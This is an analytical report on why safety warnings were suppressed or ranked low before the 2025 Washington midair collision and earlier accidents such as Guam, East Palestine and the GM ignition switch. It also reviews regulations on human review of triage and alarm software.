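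The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter and a jet can pass very close together under visual separation without breaking any rules. A reviewer looking for violations could therefore be right, by that standard, to close the report without telling anyone that the route was dangerous.

Reviewers also lacked information that could have changed their minds. A safety manager for the FAA's eastern region told investigators that reviewers did not normally search for voluntary reports, so they could miss a pilot's account of the encounter. The airlines and helicopter operators involved took no part in the reviews. The manager also said that two reviewers might disagree about how likely a collision had been.

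The NTSB's count of 874 reports continues for four months after the collision, when the FAA had already restricted helicopters near the airport. At a steady rate, about 780 of the reports would have come before the accident. Some accounts treat all 874 as warnings that preceded it. Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* describes more than 800 incidents in the three years before the collision.

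Another FAA system, PDARS, gives reason to think that some of these encounters were near midair collisions. Staff use it mainly to study how efficiently traffic flows, but it also records aircraft positions. After the accident, analysts used it to count encounters between planes using the airport and helicopters on Route 4 or the neighbouring Route 1. They found 348 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other between January 2018 and February 2025. At that rate, there would have been well over 100 between June 2022 and the accident. Distance alone doesn't make an encounter a near midair collision under the FAA's definition, and some pilots probably had the other aircraft safely in sight, but it is hard to believe that this was true every time.

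### Counting encounters together

The clearest evidence of danger came from counting encounters instead of judging each one. After the accident, analysts at ASIAS, a programme through which the FAA and the aviation industry share safety data, examined 944,179 airline take-offs and landings at the airport. They found 15,214 encounters in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and the airliner was arriving each time.

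The table compares these figures with the other main indicators.

| Indicator near the airport | Period | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA reports sent to reviewers, all aircraft | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 | 24.3 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
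| Cockpit traffic warnings caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 | 111 |
| Cockpit commands to climb or descend caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Pilots' written reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) attributes the figure of 390 encounters a month to ARIA data. The FAA therefore had the information in the system it used for triage, but nobody routinely added up the encounters. Even if every ARIA report had involved an airliner and a helicopter, reviewers would have seen only about one in 16 of these encounters.

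Lowering ARIA's cut-off would probably not have solved the problem. Manual reviews once took 15 minutes per event, so checking 390 encounters a month would have taken almost 100 hours. Reviewers were also looking for violations, so they would have closed most of the extra reports. Mapping where the encounters happened would have taken much less work. The map that the FAA made from PDARS data after the accident showed several clusters, including one at the collision site.

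Before the accident, the FAA and ASIAS tracked aggregate indicators of collision risk at airports across the country, and Washington did not stand out. But these analyses combined all the traffic at each airport, so a problem between helicopters and arriving jets was obscured by hundreds of thousands of ordinary flights. An analyst in the earlier example of thirty wards with a faulty pump would also see nothing unusual if they counted equipment reports by ward instead of by pump model.

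In 2022 the FAA introduced a better process, "barrier analysis reviews", which examine individual encounters and wider patterns together to show a control tower where its risks are. The agency stopped the reviews after three months to revise the procedure. When the NTSB reported in January 2026, the FAA was using the revised version in only a few areas and had set no date for using it nationwide.

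A small share of written reports also contained warnings. Pilots filed 16,116 reports related to the airport through one voluntary programme between February 2020 and October 2024, and 85 of them (0.5%) described close calls between planes and helicopters. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports over 11 years, and 90 of them (0.05%) described such close calls. Some accounts closely resembled the later accident. In April 2024, an airline pilot wrote that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the plane during an approach and that controllers had given no warning. The pilot suggested better separation between planes and the helicopters flying along the river.

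After the accident, the FAA used an AI model to summarise such reports for investigators. The model identified the complexity of the airspace, missed traffic warnings and evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33. This usefully demonstrates aggregate review, but the test was fairly easy because analysts already knew which airport and kind of encounter to look for.

### Which encounters did ARIA flag?

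The NTSB's report does not give the number of ARIA reports that involved helicopters or how many of the 85 closest encounters ARIA flagged. At 24 reports a month, ARIA could have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 85 that fell within its reporting period.

If ARIA flagged most of the encounters, the ranking worked well and people dismissed the warnings. If it flagged few, it missed the rest, and the scoring formula or the cut-off needs to change. The FAA could find out by comparing the list of encounters with the list ARIA flagged, then asking reviewers who don't know about the accident to judge the flagged encounters again.

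It is also unclear how unusual Washington was. The NTSB's report gives no comparable count of helicopter encounters at other airports. Radar data does not show whether pilots were using visual separation, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine. The 85 closest are more worrying, but they represent only about one in 11,000 take-offs and landings. An analyst would have needed a standard to decide that this was too many.

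The FAA had no such standard. Price reports that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, which led the NTSB to form a group to sort out the data. Investigators received only summaries of the confidential reports from pilots and controllers, and the NTSB complains that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide requested information.

### The silent zone below 900 feet

A separate indicator made the airport look safer than average. TCAS II, the airliners' collision-avoidance system, issues a traffic advisory to warn the crew of a nearby aircraft. If the danger increases, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs them to climb, descend or otherwise change their vertical speed. From February 2020 to February 2025, there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide. Washington ranked 114th of 257 airports.

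TCAS II does not issue these commands when a descending plane is less than 900 feet above the ground. Its designers chose this limit so that aircraft waiting on the ground would not trigger nuisance alerts in planes coming in to land. Modern transponders can indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, which offers another way to prevent many of these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limit.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the crew of flight 5342 heard "Traffic, traffic", with no indication of where the helicopter was. PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and this crew was busy with the landing. As the two aircraft kept converging, TCAS II suppressed any command to manoeuvre because the jet was too low. The NTSB thinks the crew would probably have followed a command, and that doing so may have prevented the collision.

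Investigators also simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system. The current version has the same height limit and would have given no command either. When they changed it to allow commands down to 300 feet, the risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%, though that result applies only to the circumstances of this accident. A lower limit could also bring back nuisance alerts during landing, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it would be safe.

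The height limit also removed evidence that could have revealed the danger earlier. PSA required pilots to report every command but not every traffic advisory, so they did not have to report a conflict below 900 feet. Analysts at ASIAS had noticed some risk by looking at commands near bridges further from the runway, but this signal disappeared closer to the airport. They could have looked instead at traffic advisories, which continue at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save them in the flight data that ASIAS receives. The other airliners recorded 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters in four years, compared with 78 commands.

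TCAS II has the same limit at every airport, so the limit alone does not explain why Washington ranked below average. But in Washington, helicopters flew at 200 feet beneath arriving jets, which put many of its most dangerous encounters where the system gives no commands. The overall rate, like the national monitoring, also mixed helicopter encounters with all other traffic.

The people who could have changed how the helicopters flew often didn't know that the helicopters had triggered TCAS commands in airliners. A pilot whose helicopter has no TCAS may never learn that it triggered one. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had triggered commands. Investigators examined 366 commands recorded within ten nautical miles of the airport and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. Of these, 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police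 or medical operators. Military helicopters made 79% of the flights on the nearby helicopter routes, however, so some may be among the other 243 cases.

The control tower had its own conflict alert, separate from TCAS II, which sounded before the collision. The controller responded about six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Such alerts were common at the airport. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, which is close to the share of false alarms in the Copenhagen dispatcher trial. The alert also sounds and looks the same however serious the conflict is, so controllers have to judge the severity themselves. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the most serious alerts easier to recognise.

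### Warnings from the control tower

Some of the airport's controllers had recognised the risk without software. In May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 collision. Controllers responded by forming a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. In later years, the group made further proposals to move the route. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why the FAA had not adopted the proposals.

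The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground and its specification for this type of chart did not include hotspots. The marks could have made pilots and controllers more alert, though they would not have separated the aircraft.

FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, which could have brought the proposals up again, but the agency could not produce records of any such review for the Washington chart. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to evaluate its routes and data and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

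Better triage might have strengthened the controllers' case, since a map of 15,214 encounters is harder to dismiss than a local committee's concerns. But the controllers had identified the right place and hazard, and the FAA still turned down their proposals. An accurate ranking could have met the same resistance, because the people reviewing ARIA's reports did not decide where helicopters flew.

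Other evidence suggests that some events never reached the FAA's databases. A quality-control specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to 2022 told investigators that staff often did not report aircraft flying too close together. She said managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. Her account may not apply to every reporting system, because other controllers said they felt comfortable using the confidential one.

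The Army had even less information. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. PDARS data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. The Army could not have discovered this by ranking reports better, because its pilots had not filed any.

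### The FAA's search for other hotspots

After the collision, the FAA put more effort into finding patterns in its safety data. At a Senate hearing in March 2025, its acting head, Chris Rocheleau, admitted that "something was missed", according to FlightGlobal. He said the FAA received tens of millions of pieces of safety data and was using machine learning and language models to search incident reports for common themes. The agency had identified ten hotspots where helicopters and airliners shared busy airspace, including Chicago and Anchorage.

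One of the main areas the FAA examined was in Los Angeles, where planes circling Van Nuys Airport fly close to planes landing at nearby Burbank. The FAA (2026) reports that it lowered the Van Nuys circuit by 200 feet for a trial in 2025 and made the change permanent in January 2026. Early data showed fewer TCAS alerts among planes arriving at Burbank, which is encouraging, but the FAA gives no figures. Washington's experience suggests checking the actual distances between aircraft as well as cockpit alerts.

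In March 2026 the FAA made a broader change, suspending visual separation between helicopters and planes near busy airports and telling controllers to use radar to keep them a set distance apart. It said its data analysis had revealed too much reliance on pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The change should also make ARIA's reports easier to judge. Where the new rule applies, a close pass that once counted as compliant is now likely to be a violation, so even a reviewer who checks only for broken rules should notice it.

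The FAA also turned to Foundry, a data-analysis tool from Palantir. Pawlyk's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026), published by Politico, reported that the agency was already using it to look for potential problems with take-offs and landings. An FAA official told Pawlyk that the work had sped up over the previous five months, helped by money from a 2025 spending law. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026), which draws on Pawlyk's reporting, puts the cost at nearly $4 million. Foundry combines hundreds of thousands of records that different agencies had kept separately, which addresses one of the main weaknesses the NTSB found.

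Its best-known reported success is at San Francisco International Airport. For decades, planes had landed there side by side on two closely spaced runways in clear weather, with pilots keeping the other plane in sight. The FAA banned the practice on March 31, 2026. According to The Independent, it did so after Foundry identified safety problems, but the article does not say what they were.

Other accounts of the ban do not mention AI. Aviation Week (2026) reported that an FAA review had found the procedure non-compliant, and Thurber (2026), in *FAA Prohibiting Side-by-side Approaches at KSFO*, attributed the change to quality-assurance work. These explanations do not rule out a role for Foundry, which could have drawn attention to the procedure before staff checked it against the rules. But staff could also have found the problem without Foundry, so the case is weak evidence of what the software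 can do.

Bloomberg Government's *FAA Warns of San Francisco Airport Delays, Adds Safety Rule* (2026) reported that the ban and runway repairs would together cut maximum arrivals from 54 an hour to 36. Aviation Week attributed nine of the 18 lost arrivals to the ban. *FAA Eases, But Doesn't Lift, SFO's Parallel Landing Restrictions* (Smits, 2026) reported that the FAA introduced a new staggered approach in August, which recovered some of the lost capacity. The FAA therefore accepted delays to remove a hazard before an accident, which it had not done when Washington's controllers asked it to move Route 4.

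Foundry looks for recurring patterns, so it could not have predicted the collision between an airliner and a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, according to The Independent. That accident resulted from a one-time combination of several causes. Because Foundry is a tool for aggregate review, it can't replace ARIA or the controllers' alerts, which deal with individual encounters.

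People review Foundry's conclusions, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. Their review should help remove false patterns, but it won't reveal hotspots the software missed. None of these accounts gives Foundry's recall, the share of real hotspots it finds. To estimate it, the FAA could give the software only the data from before several known accidents and see how high it ranked each accident's location. Washington would be a poor choice because the developers already know what happened there.

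The FAA's much larger AI project is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes SMART, which the agency began using around Washington in September 2026 under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The system predicts congestion and suggests changes, which staff are supposed to review before anyone acts on them.

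The NTSB recommended a simpler tool for finding hazards. It asked the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of where such encounters occur. Airlines, helicopter operators and outside researchers could then look for dangerous patterns themselves, including any that ARIA or Foundry had ranked low. The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft have a near miss or trigger a TCAS command. In May 2026, the FAA said it had addressed several of the recommendations and planned to address several more by the end of the year, but it did not mention the database.

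## Other accidents in which warnings were silenced or ranked low

In the Washington collision, a fixed height limit stopped the airliner's collision-avoidance system from telling the crew to climb. Investigators have found that similar rules contributed to accidents elsewhere, as did human screeners who set warnings aside in much the same way. Most of the systems described here did not learn from data, but the cases are still useful because investigators could trace individual warnings from a sensor or reporter to the person who might have acted on them.

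### Guam's low-altitude warning

On the night of August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its approach to Guam and hit high ground about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam had a Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be, so that they can tell the pilots (NTSB, *Safety Recommendation*, 2000). Flight 801 triggered no alert because the FAA had turned the warning off over almost all of Guam's airspace.

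The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes how this happened. The system had produced many nuisance alerts, so in March 1993 staff prepared new settings that allowed warnings only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring lies over open ocean and covers less than 4% of the area within 55 miles. Staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to the change as a temporary measure, but nobody documented the agreement.

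The settings took effect in February 1995. An evaluation report that July recorded that the warning system was operating but inhibited. According to the report, the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but no one could later find that notice. A new version of the software kept the same settings when it came into use in April 1996. Several people knew that the warning was off, but they had no list of withheld alerts that might have shown them the danger.

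The FAA restored the warning within 17 days of the crash, ending a "temporary" measure that had lasted two and a half years. It adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, but Guam still had about 18 a day.

*Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (NTSB, 2000) attributes the accident mainly to the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach, and to the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It lists the silenced warning and the FAA's poor management of the system as contributing factors. An alert could have prevented the crash only if the controller had passed it on and the crew had responded in time.

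### A hot bearing in Ohio

On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, and a chemical fire led to the evacuation of about 2,100 residents for five days. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) gives the bearing's temperature at the last 11 trackside detectors it passed.

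The railroad divided alerts into two classes. If a bearing was more than 200°F (111°C) hotter than the air, the system radioed an "absolute" alert to the train crew and also notified an analyst at a monitoring desk. Less urgent alerts, which went only to the analyst, covered bearings between 170°F and 200°F above air temperature, bearings much hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and sudden or steady rises in temperature.

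| Time | Detector | Degrees above air temperature | Alert | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | None | None |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Temperature spike | Analyst |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Absolute | Crew and analyst |

As the train passed Salem, a security camera not owned by the railroad filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing. Later tests showed the detector was working as intended. The ranking was wrong because the temperature reading was a poor guide to how close the bearing was to failure.

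One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, monitored alerts from the whole network. Three absolute alerts on other trains also needed attention, and the analyst did not notice the spike alert. Handling the most urgent alerts first is sensible, but the railroad had set no deadline for handling a spike alert and no procedure for escalating one that the analyst missed. The train reached the next detector 39 minutes later. The crew heard the absolute alert about a minute before the derailment, when the engineer was already slowing for a red signal.

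The train might have kept going even if the analyst had noticed the spike alert. The procedures called for the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but did not require anyone to stop the train. According to PBS, the railroad's rules would have led to no action because there had been only one raised reading. The rules required an inspection when several detectors showed a bearing getting hotter, but this bearing went from a fairly normal temperature to an absolute alert with only one reading in between.

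The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing if a spike alert had required them to stop and inspect the train, and thought more staff might also have helped. A stopping rule would probably have mattered more, because a second analyst who noticed the alert would still have had no duty to stop the train. Norfolk Southern later put two people on duty and was aiming for three.

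The industry's response focused on thresholds and detectors. Fortune (2024) reports that the six biggest railroads agreed to stop trains when a bearing was more than 170°F above air temperature. Norfolk Southern already used that threshold, and the bearing was well below it at Salem. The railroads also promised to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart, but the gaps on either side of Salem, about 10 and 20 miles, already averaged about 15.

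A limit on the longest gap between detectors could have made more difference. If the bearing had warmed steadily after Salem, a detector 15 miles farther on would have read about 220°F and alerted the crew roughly eight minutes earlier. This estimate may be optimistic, because a failing bearing can heat up fastest just before it fails.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, cutting off the engine, power steering and air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had been receiving reports of the defect since 2003. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify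 and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) examines why NHTSA did not act.

After a fatal crash involving a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt, Wisconsin state police concluded in February 2007 that the ignition switch had probably moved and prevented the air bags from deploying. They had also found five complaints about Cobalt switches on NHTSA's website. GM sent the police report to NHTSA but coded the crash as involving none of the listed vehicle systems. Two employees in NHTSA's defects office reviewed the file, and neither noted the police explanation.

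Later that year, a screener proposed an investigation into air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing four deaths and 29 crashes. A panel rejected the proposal without documenting its reasons. Staff told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood when the air bags were supposed to deploy. The panel did ask for monitoring, but the screener responsible for it left in 2008 and nobody took over.

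By 2014 one employee was doing the first screening of about 330 consumer complaints a day while spending half his time on other work. Four hours of screening a day would have given him about 44 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight more specialised screeners, and nothing ensured that anyone looked at the rest. He usually forwarded complaints about air bags that had failed to deploy. He gave engine problems lower priority, even though stalling was one of the main signs of the ignition defect.

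NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected cars between 2013, when screeners had to start recording their reasons, and the recall. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%. Eleven of those alleged that front air bags had not deployed, and the specialised screeners closed all 11 because they saw no trend or only a minimal hazard. Many of the 899 complaints the first screener set aside may have been about unrelated faults, so the 3% does not measure the share of relevant complaints he forwarded.

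Inconsistent coding made the pattern harder to see. GM used an engine code for one report of a driver's knee hitting the keys and stalling the car, an electrical code for another, and a steering code for a service bulletin about the problem. NHTSA's contractors filed a similar complaint under headlight switches. An analyst who counted reports by code would have found a few in each category. The Cobalt's rank also depended on the measure used. When the defects office compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but second for injuries and fourth for deaths.

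NHTSA also used triage software, a spam filter and text classifier called CRM114 (MERL, 2015), to decide which of the manufacturers' field reports staff should read. In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, a format that NHTSA's instructions did not allow and its filter could not read. Between then and the end of 2013, NHTSA received thirteen field reports on Cobalt air bags that may have been related to the defect. Staff reviewed only one of them before the recall and did not notice the format problem until afterwards. Comparing the number of reports received with the number scored would have revealed it much earlier.

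The defects office also preferred to open investigations that were likely to end in recalls, partly to keep its credibility with manufacturers. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in recalls. That is high precision, but it doesn't measure how many defects the office missed. Screeners became reluctant to propose investigations similar to ones managers had rejected. One did not propose investigating a car whose hood could fly open on the road, because earlier proposals about hood latches had failed.

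The Office of Inspector General made 17 recommendations, including quality checks on complaint screening, regular tests of the statistical methods and clear responsibility for monitored issues. It did not assess whether these measures would have led to an earlier recall, or whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. A later audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the defects office still did not consistently follow its procedures for escalating issues.

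### Alarm floods

In an industrial control room, a single fault can set off many alarms within minutes, which engineers call an alarm flood. Operators may then miss an important alarm even though nobody has silenced it or ranked it low. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found this problem after an explosion at a refinery in Wales in 1994. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and their screens gave no proper overview of the process. The regulator also found poor maintenance and plant modifications whose risks no one had assessed, so the flood was one of several causes.

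IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than an operator can monitor. It also recommends a critical alarm for high liquid levels in the drums that collect liquid before waste gas reaches the flare. The plant therefore has to remove alarms that need no response to make room for those that do. The FAA reduced alarms at Guam much more crudely, with settings that silenced false and genuine warnings together.

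### Which lessons apply to learned models

Some lessons apply however a system produces its scores. A language model can't rank a report it never receives, so an organisation that uses one needs to count unreadable files, as NHTSA did. A low score should also come with a deadline, which Norfolk Southern's spike alerts lacked. Someone should be responsible for reviewing each suppression rule and deciding when it ends. At Guam, nobody replaced the temporary settings until after the crash.

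A better ranking would not have been enough in any of the three main cases. At East Palestine, the rules would still have let the train continue. At NHTSA, people read some of the best evidence about the ignition switch and did not recognise what it meant. If an organisation replaces its screening software but keeps the same rules and training, people may still dismiss the same warnings even when they are ranked higher.

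Fixed rules are easier to investigate than learned models. Anyone who knows Norfolk Southern's thresholds can work out which alert a given reading triggers, and the FAA could fix Guam's warning by changing its settings. A learned model may score two similar reports differently, and its scores can change after retraining. Investigators would need the exact version of the model and the text it received to reconstruct a decision. ARIA, the FAA software in the Washington case, falls between the two because its developers tuned a formula using scores from staff.

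However, learned models can be easier to investigate than people. NHTSA could not fully explain why it had passed over complaints about the ignition switch before 2013, because screeners did not have to record their reasons. Software can save a score for every complaint, and investigators can rerun a saved model on old cases.

A modern language model might also have grouped the complaints about knees and keys, whatever codes people had given them. But if NHTSA had trained the model on its screeners' past decisions, the model could have learned to give stalling engines a low priority too.

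### Hindsight and selection

Unlike accident investigators, the people on duty did not know which warning would turn out to matter. NHTSA told the auditors that its defects staff had received more than 1.6 million records in a decade. The affected GM cars accounted for roughly 27,000 complaints, field reports and injury or death reports, only some of which described the switch. This volume makes the missed complaints easier to understand, but it is a weaker excuse in the case of the police report, which two people reviewed and which explained the defect clearly.

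Silencing the warning at Guam also had real benefits. If the old settings had produced at least 18 false alarms a day, as the adjusted ones did, turning them off spared controllers about 16,000 false alarms before the crash. At ten seconds each, those would have taken about 45 hours to deal with, which would have been worth it for a chance to prevent the accident. A bigger problem than the lost time might have been that controllers would learn to ignore the warning, as people did with unreliable alerts in some laboratory experiments. We can't tell from the accident alone how a controller used to 18 false alarms a day would have responded to a real one.

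Official accounts can also differ in emphasis. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to manage the system in its account of the Guam accident's causes. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* omits this failure from its summary of the causes and attributes the silencing to "reliability concerns".

Accident reports also leave out most of the occasions when the same rule worked. The Federal Railroad Administration's report doesn't give the number of spike alerts Norfolk Southern received in a year, or how many came from bearings about to fail. If one in ten did, stopping every train would clearly be worthwhile, but if only one in 100,000 did, the railroad would stop many trains unnecessarily and might do better to slow them until the next detector. The railroad could estimate the rate by following up all its past spike alerts, including those on trains that arrived safely.

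After the Guam accident, the FAA checked warning systems that had not been involved in an accident. It recertified all 193 sites and found one, at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where staff had not adapted the settings to a new radar. It then flew aircraft to test the warning at 23 sites and found a silenced area at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about.

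## What regulators and standards require of human review

The FAA tested its other low-altitude warning systems only after the Guam crash. Rules can require such checks in advance. Some of the rules that affect triage apply to the company that makes the software and others to the organisation that uses it, and several were written before the software existed.

### Radiology software and the reading queue

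The most explicit rule about a worklist is the US FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), which created a class of medical device for software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. The classification has applied since February 13, 2018, when the FDA granted a request from the company Viz.ai. The FDA added it to the federal code on January 22, 2020.

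The FDA's *Product Classification* entry describes software that "identifies or prioritizes" scans. A product in this class may move a scan up the list, but it "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the usual standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". It also may not mark the suspicious part of an image. Software that cleared normal X-rays without a radiologist would fall outside the class. Under this rule, a case the software misses is still read, provided that radiologists reach the end of the list, but the rule sets no limit on the delay.

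The FDA's list of risks includes "deprioritization of review of images from other patients", meaning that moving some patients forward could hold others back. Its own researchers later simulated this effect for patients with subarachnoid bleeding. The agency relies on testing and labelling by the manufacturer to control the risk. But its example of effective triage is "improved time to review of prioritized images", and a product could achieve that while everyone else waited longer.

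These duties apply only to the manufacturer. The classification doesn't require a hospital to audit unflagged scans or approve a change of cut-off. In October 2025 a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from review before sale. The FDA refused in a letter of April 1, 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons. In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology suggested that accreditation could add safeguards "beyond manufacturer- or device-level oversight" (ACR). For instance, an accreditor could ask a hospital for its own figures on missed cases.

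### Emergency calls and patients in the EU

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls, setting dispatch priorities and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

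The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of which tools are high-risk. Software that picks out life-threatening calls in a queue is high-risk even if the call-taker makes the final decision. So is software that monitors a call in progress for signs of a life-threatening emergency, as the program in the Copenhagen trial did. A tool that only transcribes the call is not high-risk.

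The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

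Most of these powers concern output that a person can see. A dispatcher can reject a false alert, but the power to override does little for the 15% of cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen program missed, unless she recognises them herself. The duty to monitor could include reading a sample of low-scored calls, though neither article mentions this. For remote identification by face or other biometrics, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control, but it has no such rule for triage.

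These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that an outside body must assess.

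Many systems will have longer to comply. If a model is on the market before its compliance date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies until then. A private ambulance company could therefore install unchanged 2027 software in 2029 without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

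### Infrastructure warnings and safety reports

The Act also lists critical infrastructure, meaning digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system in these areas is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Under the Omnibus, a system qualifies only if it is intended to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

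The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples exclude much triage software from the high-risk category. Software that manages trouble tickets for digital networks is not high-risk, nor is software that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines. A system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is also excluded, on the grounds that it is one precaution among several and a wrong warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not outages the system misses. Operators who had come to expect a warning might check less when none arrived, as Skitka's students did. The boundary is also hard to draw, because software that detects anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions is high-risk.

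Ranking written reports seems to fall mostly outside the EU AI Act's oversight duties. A nurse's report about an infusion pump and a doctor's report of a drug reaction are not emergency calls, and a nuclear condition report is more like a maintenance ticket than a fire alarm. The Act affects aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the EU's aviation law.

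### Nuclear plants and drug safety

Since 1970, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) reactor rules have required nuclear plants to ensure that conditions adverse to quality are "promptly identified and corrected". The NRC's *§ 72.172 Corrective action* uses the same words for spent fuel storage. If a condition is significant, the operator must also find its cause, prevent it from recurring and report it to "appropriate levels of management".

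This rule requires a result and leaves the method to the plant. A plant therefore can't excuse an uncorrected fault by saying that software scored the report low. But the rule doesn't require the plant to measure recall, so it can comply for years without knowing how many reports the software gets wrong. The reactor rules also require periodic audits of the whole quality programme by people who don't run the area under audit. These audits could include low-scored reports if the auditors thought to ask for them.

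The NRC compared its regulations and more than 500 guides with possible uses of AI, and concluded in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient", with some points to clarify (NRC). It left questions about particular applications, which would include report screening, for later work. In September 2025 it held a public workshop on possible gaps, and it planned further discussions with its inspectors (NRC).

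In drug safety, an AI's score can affect which legal deadline a company applies to a report. EU law gives companies 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction and 90 days to report a non-serious one, so a serious case treated as non-serious could arrive 75 days late without anyone noticing the breach. The CIOMS working group's voluntary 2025 guidance on AI suggests reviewing low-scored reports, which covers the auditor's job better than the AI Act does. Under the guidance, though, the organisation using the AI decides when it is confident enough to check less.

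### Silencing an alarm for a limited time

The most detailed rules on suppression apply to process plants such as refineries. The American standard ISA-18.2 dates from 2009, and the international standard based on it, IEC 62682, followed in 2014. Both are voluntary, although a regulator may treat them as good practice.

In the standards, "shelving" means that an operator temporarily silences an alarm. The control system must have a way to bring the alarm back, typically a timer, and operators must be able to see a list of the alarms they have shelved. The standards deal separately with alarms that the plant's logic suppresses under set conditions, as TCAS does near the ground, and with alarms that are out of service for maintenance. Changing an alarm's limit requires a formal review, and the plant must monitor and periodically audit the whole alarm system.

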